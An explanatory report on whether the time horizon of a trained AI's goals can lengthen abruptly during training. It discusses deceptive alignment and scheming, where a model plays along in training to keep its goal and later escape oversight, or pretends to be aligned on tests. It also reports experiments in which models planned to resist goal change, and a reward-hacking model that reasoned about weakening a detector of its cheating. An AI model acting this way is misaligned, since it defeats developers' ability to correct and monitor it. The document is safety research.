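# Whether the time horizon of a learned system's objectives can shift abruptly during training

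## What an objective's time horizon is, and what would count as an abrupt shift

The time horizon of an objective is how far into the future outcomes still affect the choices of the person or system that holds it. A day trader and a forester may both want money, but the trader looks hours ahead and the forester decades. Similarly, a trained AI system might act only on the basis of results within the current task, or it might also take into account results a year from now.

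Some arguments about dangerous AI depend on a system caring about outcomes much further in the future than any its training rewarded. These arguments do not establish whether a system could come to care about such outcomes suddenly, partway through training, or only gradually. No published study seems to have tracked the time horizon of a model's objectives during training, so the evidence has to come from research on related questions.

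### Training, episodes and discounting

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by gradient descent. The training program runs the network on a batch of data, scores the result, and works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower the score. It then moves all the parameters a little way in the direction that improves the score fastest, and starts again with the next batch. Write θ for the parameters, S for the score on the current batch, and η for a small number, the learning rate, that fixes the size of the step. One step is then

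θ(new) = θ(old) + η · ∇S(θ(old))

where ∇S, the gradient, is the list of slopes, one for each parameter. The formula contains only the current batch. Later batches, and the world after training, do not appear in it.

Suppose an agent moves around a simulated world picking up coins. After ten minutes the program counts the coins, treats the count as the agent's reward, adjusts the parameters and resets the world. Each ten-minute stretch is an episode. After enough episodes the agent collects coins well, but its skill doesn't show what its objective is. It may want coins only in this episode, or it may want as many as possible over all time and collect the ones within reach because they add to that total. Joe Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, gives nearly the same example and points out that the two objectives could earn identical reward. If they do, we can't tell from the reward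 which objective the agent has.

The usual way to put a number on concern for the future is the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now counts for γ to the power k of its face value, so a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is worth

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a coin ten steps away is worth about a third of a coin now. With γ at 0.99, it is worth about nine-tenths. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which serves as a rough horizon of 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when it is 0.99. At γ = 0 only the immediate coin counts, and at γ = 1 a coin counts the same whenever it comes.

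A myopic agent is indifferent to everything past some short limit, such as a single step, the current answer or the current episode. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum essay on whether such agents would be safe, calls the extreme case "time-limited myopic" and describes it as having a discount rate of zero. The essay means a discount factor of zero, but economists use "a discount rate of zero" for a person who does not discount at all.

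Engineers choose γ when they set up training, but the trained agent's own objective may not match it. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, and says that the training might produce the cognition but is not sufficient for it. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet said precisely what myopic cognition is. The lack of a precise definition affects the rest of this report, because claiming that a horizon jumped requires a way to say what it was before.

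### Five things that go by the name of horizon

People use "horizon" to mean several properties of a system, which can vary independently. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, added another with its widely quoted "time horizon".

| Sense | Meaning | In the coin example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective horizon | How far ahead outcomes still affect the system's choices, when it knows it can influence them | Would it give up a coin now for two coins next week? |
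| Planning horizon | How far ahead it can predict events and work out a course of action | Can it find a route that pays off only in the ninth minute? |
| Believed influence | How much of the future it thinks its actions can reach | Does it think the world resets after ten minutes? |
| Credit-assignment span | How long after an action a reward can still strengthen that action in training | Do coins in minute nine reinforce a choice made in minute one? |
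| METR's time horizon | The length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that a model completes half the time | How long would a person need for the coin hunts at which it succeeds half the time? |

The question here concerns the objective horizon, and a system's planning horizon reveals little about it. A chess program may search twenty moves deep even though its objective covers nothing after checkmate. Similarly, a rising METR figure shows that models can complete longer tasks, but not that their objectives extend further into the future. A model could finish a week-long programming task without having any objective about what happens to the code afterward.

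Believed influence is harder to separate from caring, since the two can produce the same behaviour. An agent that wants coins over all time, but thinks the world ends at the ten-minute bell, acts just like one that wants coins only in this episode. If it learns that the world continues, its behaviour may change at once. An observer could mistake this for a sudden lengthening of the objective's horizon, when only the agent's belief has changed.

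An agent that cares only about immediate reward can also behave as if it cared about later episodes. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, an agent can press a button that brings +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about this episode's reward should press it. But suppose the penalty falls on every agent acting after step 1,000, and the agent does not know which step it has reached. If it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is past step 1,000, the expected loss is greater than the gain of 1, so it avoids pressing the button to protect its own immediate reward.

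The essay gives a second reason the agent might refrain from pressing. The agent may reason that its predecessor, built exactly like itself, made the same choice it is making now. On that reasoning, if it refrains, it has also escaped the −10 and ends up nine points better off than if it presses. So an agent can pass up an immediate gain, apparently for the sake of later episodes, even though its objective covers only the present episode. A single choice that looks far-sighted is weak evidence of a long objective horizon unless one also knows what the system believes.

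### Where an episode really ends

A beyond-episode goal is one about outcomes after the episode ends. Whether the coin agent has one depends on when its episode ends, and the person who set the ten-minute timer may be wrong about when that is.

Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit of time that developers call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the span after an action over which training actively pressures the model to optimise. Its length depends on which consequences causally affect the gradients. If no gradient was ever sensitive to what happened more than ten minutes after an action, the model could ignore everything past ten minutes and training would never correct it. The incentivized episode also cannot be longer than the whole training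 run. Training that ran from 1 January to 1 July cannot have penalised a model for neglecting consequences more than six months after an action.

The two kinds of episode do not always coincide. Carlsmith describes a game in which, each day, an agent either takes 1 unit of reward or gives 10 units to the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode. Krueger and colleagues tested simple agents on a game of this kind in 2020. Basic policy-gradient training, which strengthens the actions that led to reward, taught agents to take the 1 unit, so in that case the two kinds of episode coincided. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, sometimes taught agents to give, even when it was set to ignore reward from later episodes. Of five such agents whose results Carlsmith reprints, three learned to take and two gave almost 90 per cent of the time.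 The agents that gave probably did so because an agent that usually gives has usually just received 10 units, and a crude estimate attributes that reward to giving.

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, but an episode may span more than one prediction. As Carlsmith understands it, the design of these networks gives them an incentive during training to do work at one position that helps with later tokens. Selection among whole agents can also lengthen the episode. Suppose developers let 1,000 agents play 100 games each and keep whichever does best in the last game. An agent that sacrifices earlier games to prepare for the last has an advantage, though Carlsmith thinks this pressure may be much weaker than that of gradient descent.

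If the coin agent's environment resets imperfectly, so that coins buried in one episode can be dug up in the next, some training methods may reward burying them. In that case, the horizon of an agent that buries coins extends only as far as its training incentives do. Any report that an agent's horizon has suddenly moved beyond the episode has to rule out this explanation first.

The definition is harder to apply when a longer-term goal earns more reward within the ten-minute episode, for instance because it is simpler and leaves the agent more capacity for finding coins. Carlsmith accepts that training then pressures the model towards the longer-term goal. He still calls the goal beyond-episode, because outcomes after the episode never affected the gradients, but he admits that an exact definition may be tricky.

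### Abrupt shift and drift

Because the learning rate η is small, each step of gradient descent changes the parameters only slightly. The dispute is therefore about how quickly an objective's time horizon can change during training, and whether anyone could observe the intermediate states.

An abrupt shift here means a change completed in a small fraction of training, with long stretches of little change before and after it. Drift is a change spread over much of training, with observable intermediate states. Suppose the coin agent trains for 100,000 steps and ends up with the objective of collecting coins over all time, and developers save a copy of its parameters (a checkpoint) every 1,000 steps. Under drift, the horizon might be ten minutes at step 20,000, an hour at step 40,000 and a day at step 60,000. In an abrupt shift, it might stay at ten minutes until step 50,000 and be unlimited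 by step 50,500. The parameters also pass through intermediate values during those 500 steps, but the checkpoints would miss them. Any exact cut-off for calling a shift abrupt, such as 1 or 5 per cent of training, is a convention.

Whether a shift counts as abrupt also depends on the measure, so anyone who claims an abrupt shift should say which measure they used. Suppose the discount factor γ implied by an agent's choices rises at a constant rate from 0.9 to 0.999 during training. That change is gradual, but the corresponding horizon, roughly 1/(1−γ), grows from 10 steps to only about 20 by halfway through training and about 92 by nine-tenths of the way, then rises to 1,000 in the last tenth. Even on a logarithmic scale, about half the increase in the horizon happens in that last tenth.

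Intermediate horizons may not exist for some objectives. "Coins in this episode" is "coins" with a restriction, and an agent could lose the restriction without passing through "coins this week". The influence of each objective on the agent's choices might instead change gradually, so that the agent acts on the short objective in most situations and on the unlimited one in a growing minority. If that minority grows over much of training, the change still counts as drift, even though no checkpoint would have a horizon of a week.

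### Why the speed matters

Deceptive alignment occurs when a system does what training rewards in order to keep a different goal intact for later. It requires a goal that outlasts the episode, since a system that cares only about the current episode has no reason to protect its goal for later. It also requires situational awareness, which means the system knows that it is a model in training and how training may change it. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a closely related behaviour called scheming, in which a system performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. Carlsmith personally estimates the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent if the standard methods of the time are used to train a coherently goal-directed, situationally aware model of somewhat better than human ability on long and varied real-world tasks.

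Suppose the coin agent's horizon has grown from ten minutes to a day, and the agent knows nothing about training. It sometimes gives up coins today to have more tomorrow, and these sacrifices reduce its reward. Before a model has situational awareness, gradient descent penalises such goals whenever they reduce reward on the episode, which Carlsmith counts among the reasons for comfort. Testers can also see the sacrifices. Once the agent understands that it is being trained, a long horizon may give it a reason to collect coins exactly as asked, and testers would then have no sacrifices to see. Carlsmith warns that detection may be quite difficult at that point, because schemers pretend to be aligned on the tests meant to expose them.

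If a model's time horizon starts to lengthen slowly before the model has situational awareness, developers have a series of checkpoints at which to catch the change, and time to alter the training. An abrupt shift may leave no useful checkpoint between the old horizon and the new one. But slow change helps only if someone measures it, and a sudden shift in a model that does not yet know it is in training would still show in its behaviour afterwards. The worst case is a shift that finishes just as the model becomes able to hide it.

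### Where the question was posed

The question came up in this form in early 2023, in a discussion of posts by David Wheaton, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as DavidW. His main post, dated 21 February 2023, put the chance of deceptive alignment arising by default at under 1 per cent. It later won one of two second prizes, worth $37,500, in the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

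Wheaton's case depends heavily on timing. As DavidW argued in the comments, deception is worthwhile only if a model values what it could achieve after escaping oversight more than what it could achieve before. When a long training process lies ahead, that requires a very long horizon. A horizon slightly longer than the episode would not be enough, since a coin agent that cares only about the next hour gains nothing from months of pretence. Wheaton's case also requires the model to stay myopic only until training has pointed it at the goal its developers intended. Slow or late growth of the horizon would allow enough time for that, but a sudden early increase might not.

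Aaron Scher, a commenter, found this the most persuasive of Wheaton's arguments but questioned it. He wrote that the time span over which a model cares about its goals is "plausibly a measure that will be discontinuous". He pictured a model's concern moving from the next token to the whole response, then perhaps to all of its own performance ever, and then to that of all similar models. Only the first two steps lengthen the time span; the third adds other models' performance. Scher compared the change to people taking up longtermism, the view that the far future matters greatly. He said he was not confident and that Wheaton might well be right.

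His suggestion requires only that training settle at a few points and move quickly between them, not that the parameters literally jump. DavidW replied that gradient descent would still have to start each move, and that it could do so only if an infinitesimal shift towards a longer-term goal improved performance on the current batch.

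## Whether small training steps can lead to a long-horizon goal

In *Doesn't deceptive alignment require long-term goals?*, a set of forum comments, DavidW replied to Scher that training might never produce a goal reaching years ahead, even one that would score very well once fully formed, if the first small changes toward it lowered the score or left it unchanged. This is because each training step follows only the slope at the network's current position.

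### Wheaton's argument from the local slope

Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* assumes that developers will build advanced systems much as they build chatbots. They would first pre-train a network to predict a vast amount of text, then use human feedback on many kinds of task to fine-tune it to follow instructions within ethical limits.

He then grants most of what his opponents need by supposing that a system partway through pre-training has the wrong goal and already understands that training may change it, but cares only about the near future. The system lacks only a long horizon to be deceptively aligned. Would the next update lengthen its horizon a little?

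A slightly longer horizon at first makes an agent perform worse in training. If the coin agent cares about the next eleven minutes instead of ten, it will sometimes pass up a coin in minute nine to get two in minute eleven. The program stops counting at minute ten, so the agent's score falls and later updates shorten its horizon again. DavidW adds that a system that cares about the future must sometimes sacrifice the present for it, and asks what it would mean to say that it cares if it never does.

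Deceptive alignment can raise the training score, because a system that wants to protect its goal does what training rewards. But the benefit to the system comes only after oversight ends, so the deception is worthwhile only if the system cares enough about what happens then. Wheaton points out that pre-training covers something like the whole internet, and that oversight would probably stay strong for much of fine-tuning as well. A system that understood its position would therefore expect to wait a very long time.

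A rough calculation, which is not Wheaton's, gives an idea of the horizon required. Suppose the coin agent expects 10,000 more episodes of training. Playing along costs it one unit of what it wants in each of them, and afterwards brings it g units in every episode for ever. With a discount factor γ per episode, playing along pays when

γ^10,000 · g > 1 − γ^10,000

If g is 1, γ has to exceed about 0.99993, a horizon of about 14,000 episodes. If g is 99, a horizon of about 2,200 episodes is enough. Lengthening the horizon from one episode to two, or from ten to twenty, does not change the agent's choice. An agent that always takes the better option will not play along until γ passes the threshold, so below it the slope reflects the disadvantage of a longer horizon but not the benefit.

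How much reward a system loses by having a long-horizon goal depends on the training environment. An agent that never gets a chance to trade coins now for coins later loses little by caring about later coins. Carlsmith thinks that systems with such goals will often still earn less than the maximum reward, because they spend effort on consequences that don't affect the gradients. Wheaton argues that pre-training scores each predicted word separately, so there is no incentive to predict one word badly for the sake of a later one. Carlsmith's earlier point about work that helps with later tokens qualifies this argument, but only within one stretch of text.

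Wheaton expects developers to reward long-term results on purpose. If they lengthen episodes gradually, each small extension of the system's horizon is rewarded, so the local-slope argument does not rule out a long-horizon goal. Wheaton replies that rewarding a system for later events just makes the episode longer, and that the system would probably not come to care about events much beyond it. A goal spanning decades might then need decades of training data. He also expects developers to start with short tasks, which would give the system time to adopt the intended goal first. DavidW (2023), in *Order Matters for Deceptive Alignment*, had already suggested delaying training on long horizons for this reason.

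### Two traits that are useless apart

The second argument concerns situational awareness, which deceptive alignment requires along with a long-term goal. Each partial derivative in the gradient measures the effect of changing one parameter while the others stay fixed. DavidW assumes that different parameters represent the two traits, so a small increase in either awareness or horizon length brings no benefit to a system that lacks the other trait. He concludes that neither partial derivative should point towards its trait unless the system already has the other one.

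The assumption that the two traits have separate parameters matters less than it seems. Suppose the benefit depends on the product of the traits, a·b. Changing any parameter, including one that affects both traits, changes the product at the rate a·b′ + b·a′, where a′ and b′ are the rates at which a and b change with that parameter. If a and b are both exactly zero, the product's rate of change is zero whether or not the traits share parameters.

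It matters whether both partial derivatives are exactly zero. Another commenter suggested to DavidW that a system working as an assistant to AI developers might learn how they train similar models, then apply that knowledge to itself. This could happen even if reasoning better about its own gradients had never earned it any reward. DavidW accepted that language models will have the basic concepts, but thought a model would probably need further updates before it used them to reason about itself. If awareness does arise this way, the partial-derivative argument no longer applies to the horizon, and Wheaton has to rely on his other argument, that a slight extension of the horizon is too short to be worth anything.

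### Whether training can "notice" a distant benefit

Carlsmith examines the same obstacle for goals that training creates because they lead to scheming. In his example, developers train an AI to help with science honestly and harmlessly, but it develops a short-term curiosity instead. Because this curiosity earns less than the maximum reward, training might replace it with the intended goal or with a desire for reward in the current episode. Training might also extend the curiosity far into the future, so that the AI behaves well now to be free to satisfy it later.

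For small training steps to turn a short-term goal into a scheming one, according to Carlsmith, there must be a continuous path between them made of tiny parameter changes that each improve reward. He doubts that such a path exists in some of the best-known stories about scheming. For example, making an AI's curiosity slightly more far-sighted may not lead to scheming at all if the AI still could not escape modification within its new horizon. Removing the time limit altogether would avoid that problem, but it isn't clear that a tiny adjustment could remove it.

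Some accounts of scheming also assume that a system's goal is stored separately from the machinery that pursues it, so that a new goal would immediately put all of that machinery to work. Carlsmith is sceptical that human minds are built this way. He gives the example of a man devoted to his family, whom no tiny change to his synapses would turn into a longtermist. If AI systems don't store goals separately either, training has to change much more than a time limit before any benefit appears.

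He still does not rule the path out. People have poor intuitions about where small improvements can lead in a high-dimensional space, and he gives the evolution of eyes as an example. Even a patch of light-sensitive skin is useful, so small useful changes can lead to a complete eye, though this can seem impossible. Gradient descent may work as well as it does because high-dimensional spaces often contain routes that nobody would have guessed.

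A network with billions of parameters rarely gets stuck during training, because some small change to the parameters usually improves its score. But that change need not lengthen the time horizon of the network's goals. In Carlsmith's example, the AI could improve just as well by becoming more honest and helpful, and training follows whichever combination of changes improves the score most at the time.

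### Many long-term goals and few short-term ones

On the other side, a commenter on Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022) argued that training can easily push towards long-term goals. The essay itself argues that AI systems with long-term goals may have little advantage over people who use AI systems with short-term ones. According to the commenter, a capable agent with almost any long-term goal would want a low loss (the measure of error that training reduces), since a low loss keeps training from changing the goal. Only a very narrow range of short-term goals, essentially the goal of minimising the loss, would lead to equally good results.

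The commenter also expected training to push towards the precise short-term goals that do well, and thought it was a messy empirical question whether short-term or long-term goals would result. They saw perhaps a 25 per cent chance that the problem both becomes serious soon enough to matter and resists simple fixes.

One of the essay's authors called the story speculative but plausible. The author expected an agent whose short-term goal matches what training rewards to do better than one that wants a low loss only as a means to something else, because the first agent draws on more data. Gradient descent can improve it using evidence from all its episodes, while the second agent has to work out by its own reasoning, usually within one episode, how to get a low loss. Whether the first agent would do better depends on how good the second agent's reasoning has become. The commenter thought the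 second agent need only be competent enough to see that it should avoid what training penalises, even if it remained worse than people at long-term reasoning.

If training picked at random among all networks with a low loss, we could predict the likelier kind of goal by counting which kind is more numerous. But training starts from a particular network and changes it in small steps. Goals such as "collect coins for all time" and "build a mint in fifty years" both produce good behaviour in an agent that has decided to do what training rewards, but can lower the reward of an agent that has not. Many networks with long-horizon goals could therefore have a low loss even if no series of small improvements leads to any of them.

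Commenters on Wheaton's post discussed this difficulty. One imagined a system that first learns a decent goal and later becomes so good at prediction that a large class of long-term goals would score as well or better, at which point training might push it towards one of them. Another replied that a system seeks X because seeking X earned reward, and that seeking X will continue to earn reward. By default, updates therefore move the system around within the basin of X-seeking policies, not into a different basin that happens to score well for unrelated reasons. A basin here is a region of parameter space from which small improvements lead back to the same kind of solution.

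This reply is persuasive for a system whose present goal already earns nearly all the available reward. It is less persuasive for Carlsmith's curious AI, because training will eventually penalise that AI's goal anyway. The reply also assumes that a different goal means a different basin. "Coins in this episode" and "coins over all time" may belong to a single basin if the agent behaves identically under both and nothing in training separates them. In that case the slope does not push the agent towards either goal, and its time horizon can change without a leap between basins.

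In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger called turning a system's imperfect goals into long-term ones "a really short and simple modification". Robert Kirk objected in a comment that the system must first have some conception of the long term and be able to plan that far. He added that some of its goals might depend on time, such as starting to wrap up when a task is nearly due, and that these have no obvious long-term version. Kirk also argued that a system that understands its training well enough to game it already represents what training rewards, so pointing its goal directly at that representation should be at least as easy as making some other goal long-term.

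Hubinger's own estimates vary with the kind of training, which suggests that he does not think simplicity settles the matter either. He thought deceptively aligned models were about 80 per cent likely if reinforcement learning in complex environments is the first path to transformative AI, and about 30 per cent likely if language modelling is. He asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

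### A toy model with two traits

A small calculation makes it possible to check the partial-derivative argument. It is an illustration and does not describe any real network. Let a stand for the length of the system's horizon, where 0 means that it cares only about the episode and 1 means that it looks far enough ahead for playing along to be fully worthwhile. Let b stand for situational awareness on the same scale. Since each is useless without the other, let the loss depend on their product:

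L = ½(1 − ab)²

Gradient descent with very small steps then changes the traits at the rates

da/dt = b(1 − ab)  and  db/dt = a(1 − ab)

where t is the amount of training so far. At a = b = 0 both rates are zero, as DavidW's argument requires. But this point is a saddle: raising either trait alone leaves the loss unchanged, while raising both together lowers it. A system that starts there exactly will stay, and one that starts with a trace of both traits will leave. When a and b are small and equal, each grows at a rate equal to its own size, which is exponential growth.

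If the two traits stay equal, their product u = ab obeys

du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

If each trait starts at 0.001, u starts at 0.000001 and takes 6.9 units of time to reach one half. Its rise from 10 per cent to 90 per cent takes only 2.2 units. For most of the wait, an observer would find almost nothing, and the partial derivatives would be close to zero.

The same calculation gives the following times when the benefit requires one trait or three. With three traits, the loss depends on their product.

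| Number of traits | Starting value of each | Time until the benefit reaches one half | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.001 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Two | 0.001 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Two | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 2.2 |
| Three | 0.001 | 999 | 2.0 |

The rise takes about as long in every row, including the first, where the trait is useful by itself and there is no plateau. Needing two traits at once delays the change but doesn't make it faster. The rise looks sudden only in comparison with the wait before it. With two traits of 0.001, it still takes up over a quarter of the time that u needs to reach 90 per cent, which is too large a fraction of training to count as an abrupt shift. With three traits, it takes up about 0.2 per cent of that time.

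The third case may be closer to Wheaton's account. He lists four properties that deceptive alignment requires: goal-directed behaviour, a long horizon, an understanding of what training is meant to achieve, and situational awareness. If several of these started near zero and helped only in combination, the change would be very abrupt, though training might well end before it happened.

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013), Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli showed mathematically that plateaus of this kind occur in simple networks. A deep linear network passes its input through several layers that only multiply and add, so the strength of its response to any pattern is a product of weights from different layers. In a network with two layers of weights and small, balanced starting values, the strength u of the response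 to each pattern grows at a rate proportional to 2u(s − u), where s is how strongly the pattern appears in the data. The toy model is the case of one pattern with s equal to 1. When there are several patterns, the network learns the stronger ones earlier, and each emerges after its own plateau.

These results show that gradient descent can pass through a region where the slope is almost zero and then reduce the loss quickly. The mathematics is not evidence about whether a system's time horizon and its situational awareness combine like the weights of two layers.

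The order in which a network learns things also bears on Wheaton's claim about timing. Suppose the system can also remove the same error by adopting the intended goal directly, and let g measure its progress in doing so. The loss becomes ½(1 − g − ab)². The direct route needs only one trait, so it starts improving at once and shrinks the error that was pushing a and b upward. If all three learn at the same basic speed and a and b again start at 0.001, ab grows only about sevenfold, to roughly 0.000007, before the error is gone and growth stops. The direct route would have to be roughly seven times slower for a and b to have a serious chance of developing. In this version, the result Wheaton expects follows without any short-term disadvantage, provided that the intended goal is available as a direct route and removes all of the error.

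### Adding the short-term cost

Wheaton's first argument was that a slightly longer horizon costs reward now. Leave out the direct route again and add a cost of c for each unit of either trait:

L = ½(1 − ab)² + c(a + b)

Near zero, a now changes at a rate of about b − c, and b at about a − c. Each trait grows only if the other exceeds c, so small amounts of both disappear. When c = 0.1 and the traits start out equal, they shrink to zero if they start below about 0.1, and rise to about 0.95 if they start just above it. This higher state has a much lower loss than zero, but small improvements from zero never lead to it. If c is greater than about 0.385, no such state exists and both traits disappear from any starting point.

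The two traits do not have to start equal. When both are small, they pass the threshold roughly when their sum exceeds 2c. With c = 0.1, a system with awareness of 0.25 and no concern for the future is past the threshold. Its awareness declines a little at first while its horizon lengthens, and then both rise. In this model, situational awareness from reading about machine learning could be enough to start the horizon growing.

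The toy model is too favorable to Wheaton's opponents here because it assumes that the first small increase in *a* brings a small benefit to any system with some awareness. Wheaton holds that an increase brings no benefit until the horizon extends past the end of oversight. If the benefit is zero until *a* reaches some value *h*, then below *h* the horizon shrinks at the rate *c*, whatever the system knows about its training. This is the strongest version of his case, and it does not depend on the claim that the two traits are useless without each other.

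This depends on the horizon's length being the quantity that changes. If one part of a system already has an unlimited goal, training could instead increase that part's influence on what the system does. In a case Carlsmith describes, a long-term curiosity arises as one drive among many and leads to a little scheming. Training then gives more and more of the system's resources to the machinery involved, because each increase improves reward slightly. We could then read a as the share of choices that the unlimited goal controls. Small increases in that share can improve reward from the beginning, provided the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, without any intermediate horizon. Carlsmith treats the long-term goal as having arisen independently of scheming, so the example doesn't explain where the goal came from.

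Real training is also noisier than these equations. Each batch is a sample of the data, so its slope differs somewhat from the slope over all the data, and the steps are small but not infinitesimal. If playing along carries no penalty, noise will almost certainly move the traits off exact zero, which lets training leave the saddle. With a penalty, noise would have to carry the system over a barrier. For small c, the loss at the lowest point of the barrier is about c² above the loss at zero. At c = 0.1, the loss has to rise by about 0.01 before it can fall by about 0.3.

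How long training takes to cross a loss barrier depends heavily on the noise. In the standard physical model of a particle under random forces, the average wait grows exponentially with the height of the barrier relative to the strength of the noise. Gradient noise, unlike the noise in that model, varies across parameter space, and training may also favour broad regions over narrow ones, a subject studied in singular learning theory. Noise may therefore make a first step that raises the loss possible, but nobody can calculate the odds for a real network without knowing its barriers.

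### Whether the change can start, and how fast it then goes

Scher and DavidW were partly answering different questions. Scher's suggestion was about speed. DavidW allowed that long-term goals might emerge very rapidly under some pressure, but doubted that the process could begin. Both could be right. In the toy model with a cost, a system below the threshold never develops a long horizon, while a system just above it develops one quickly after a delay.

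Examples of sudden learning are therefore weak evidence against Wheaton, because they show that some changes are fast once the gradient favours them, which he can accept. But his argument gives little reason to expect a change that starts in some other way to be slow. A barrier that keeps the horizon near zero for most of training does not slow the horizon's growth once the barrier is passed.

Wheaton's argument about whether a change can start is strongest for a system that has no long-term goal, in training that often makes it choose between reward now and gains later. Each small extension of its horizon then loses some reward, and the benefit that would make up for the loss is thousands of episodes away. The argument is much weaker if training rarely offers that choice, since the loss may then be close to zero. It also offers little reassurance if the system has a long-term goal for some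 other reason, such as having learned a simple goal that never had a time limit. The benefit would then not be distant, because a system that came to understand its situation could start playing along immediately.

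## How a long horizon could arise without being rewarded

Wheaton's argument applies to a system that begins with a short horizon and has to lengthen it in small steps. But a system might develop a long-term goal for reasons unrelated to any benefit from deception. Carlsmith calls such goals "training-game-independent" and thinks most stories about scheming begin with one. Several of these stories don't require the system's horizon to lengthen.

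### Goals that never had a limit

A goal may extend into the far future because nothing in training set a time limit on it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) suggests that a network might represent "follow instructions" more simply than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". *Non-myopia stories*, a forum post that gathers such arguments, compares an AI that collects stamps indefinitely with one that collects them until 11:59 tonight. Both arguments rely on simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions rather than complicated ones that fit the training data equally well.

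A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the time limit takes ten extra bits to describe, and each extra bit halves the probability that training finds a goal. The unlimited goal is then about a thousand times more likely than the limited one, provided both earn the same reward. Nobody knows how many extra bits a real network would need, or whether its bias toward simpler goals is that strong.

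In Carlsmith's example, a model has five minutes to solve each maths problem. It may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, with no time limit. Training would penalise the model if it spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the century. But if the model never thinks of writing such a letter, or never expects one to work, training would not penalise it for having a goal with no time limit.

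A more serious problem for the simplicity argument is that some simple goals have a short reach even though they contain no time limit. Carlsmith notes that a model might care that its answer is honest without caring about anything the answer causes. The simplicity argument works for goals about the state of the world, such as how many stamps exist, but training may produce something else. One commenter on *Non-myopia stories* expected the stamp collector to repeat the kinds of behaviour that had brought it stamps before, which need not involve predicting stamps. Another replied that training would favour an agent that plans ahead because it would do better. That seems right for tasks that reward planning, but it leaves open how far ahead the planner's goal extends.

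Ngo and colleagues offer some evidence that networks often generalize beyond their training. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. Other networks solve longer versions of a problem than those used in fine-tuning. But these are mostly examples of abilities generalizing, and a network that can solve longer problems does not necessarily have objectives that concern later outcomes.

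If simplicity shapes the horizon, it probably doesn't do so gradually. Carlsmith doubts that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month". If all finite limits are about equally complicated, simplicity favours having no limit but doesn't favour an hour over five minutes. The goal would then either have no limit when it forms, so there would be no shift to observe, or lose its limit without passing through intermediate lengths. In both cases, the unlimited goal's influence on behaviour could still grow slowly.

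### Limits in the wrong unit

A model might learn a limit on its horizon but measure it in something other than calendar time. Carlsmith suggests simulated time steps, tokens, or the 100 clicks that an assistant is allowed for a task. None of these converts reliably into hours, because developers can pause training or run a simulation faster, and a user can wait days before replying.

Suppose the coin agent cares about the next 600 steps. At one step per second, that is exactly its ten-minute episode. If its developers then connect it to equipment that takes an hour per step, the same 600 steps last 25 days. The new equipment abruptly makes the horizon 3,600 times longer in calendar time, although the horizon is still 600 steps and no parameter has changed.

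Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if its limit holds in calendar time. But the mismatch can also shorten a horizon. At a hundred steps per second, the coin agent would look only six seconds ahead.

### Latent goals and how to train against them

An agent that wants coins over all time can look like one with a ten-minute goal until it learns that the world continues after the ten minutes end. If it also learns that training may change what it wants, it may decide that it will get more coins in the long run if training leaves it unchanged. Its behaviour, or at least its reason for behaving well, then changes suddenly, while its objective stays the same.

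The change can be as fast as learning a fact, and might follow a single sentence in the agent's input without any further training. In Carlsmith's other version, a scientist AI understands its training first and only later develops a general wish to understand the universe. In that case, the objective itself changes, and neither its simplicity nor the AI's awareness determines how quickly.

In a 2025 update, Ngo and colleagues cite experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues in which some of Anthropic's Claude models planned past the end of an episode to keep training from changing their goals. So trained language models can be concerned with what happens after an episode ends. The experiments do not show when in training this concern arose, or whether it was latent before then.

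Carlsmith proposes a direct way to train against a latent goal before the model becomes situationally aware. Developers would give the model chances to trade reward now for more of its goal later, and penalise it when it accepts. For example, an agent that wants coins over all time will turn down one coin now to get two in the next episode, and the next update will weaken whatever made it wait.

The offer tests the agent's goal only if the agent knows that there will be a next episode and that its choice affects what happens there. Developers must therefore teach the agent this part of situational awareness while it remains ignorant of the rest. This may be easy for an agent in a simulated world, but with a language model that has read about machine learning in pre-training, developers may have only a brief opportunity or none. Once the model knows the rest, it can hide its goal by refusing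 the trade.

The penalty might make the agent lose interest in later coins, or it might only teach the agent to turn down offers that look like the ones in the tests. Carlsmith leaves open whether the tests could be varied and thorough enough to remove such goals reliably.

Developers don't want to remove every concern for the future. Carlsmith points out that a company training a chatbot to be harmless wants it to refuse help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. Training that penalised all attention to distant consequences would weaken that refusal. The tests would have to target the pursuit of later gains without discouraging the avoidance of later harms, and models may not represent these separately.

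### Reward for one copy or for all of them

An AI that wants reward might or might not care about reward in later episodes. According to *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, a 2026 forum post, it might want only the reward that reinforces its current actions, or it might want reward for every model with the same parameters, including copies in later episodes. Scher had earlier raised a related possibility, that a model's concern might spread to all similar models.

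A model could learn the broader goal first. Text on the internet usually refers to an AI by its model name, as a single thing, and developers train all copies to share a consistent character. A model that learns to seek reward after such training may already think of all the copies as itself. The post acknowledges that its empirical evidence is weak. Researchers built a model to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored, then asked it to write a prompt for a detector of this cheating. The model reasoned about how to weaken the detector, even though the detector would not be used on that episode.

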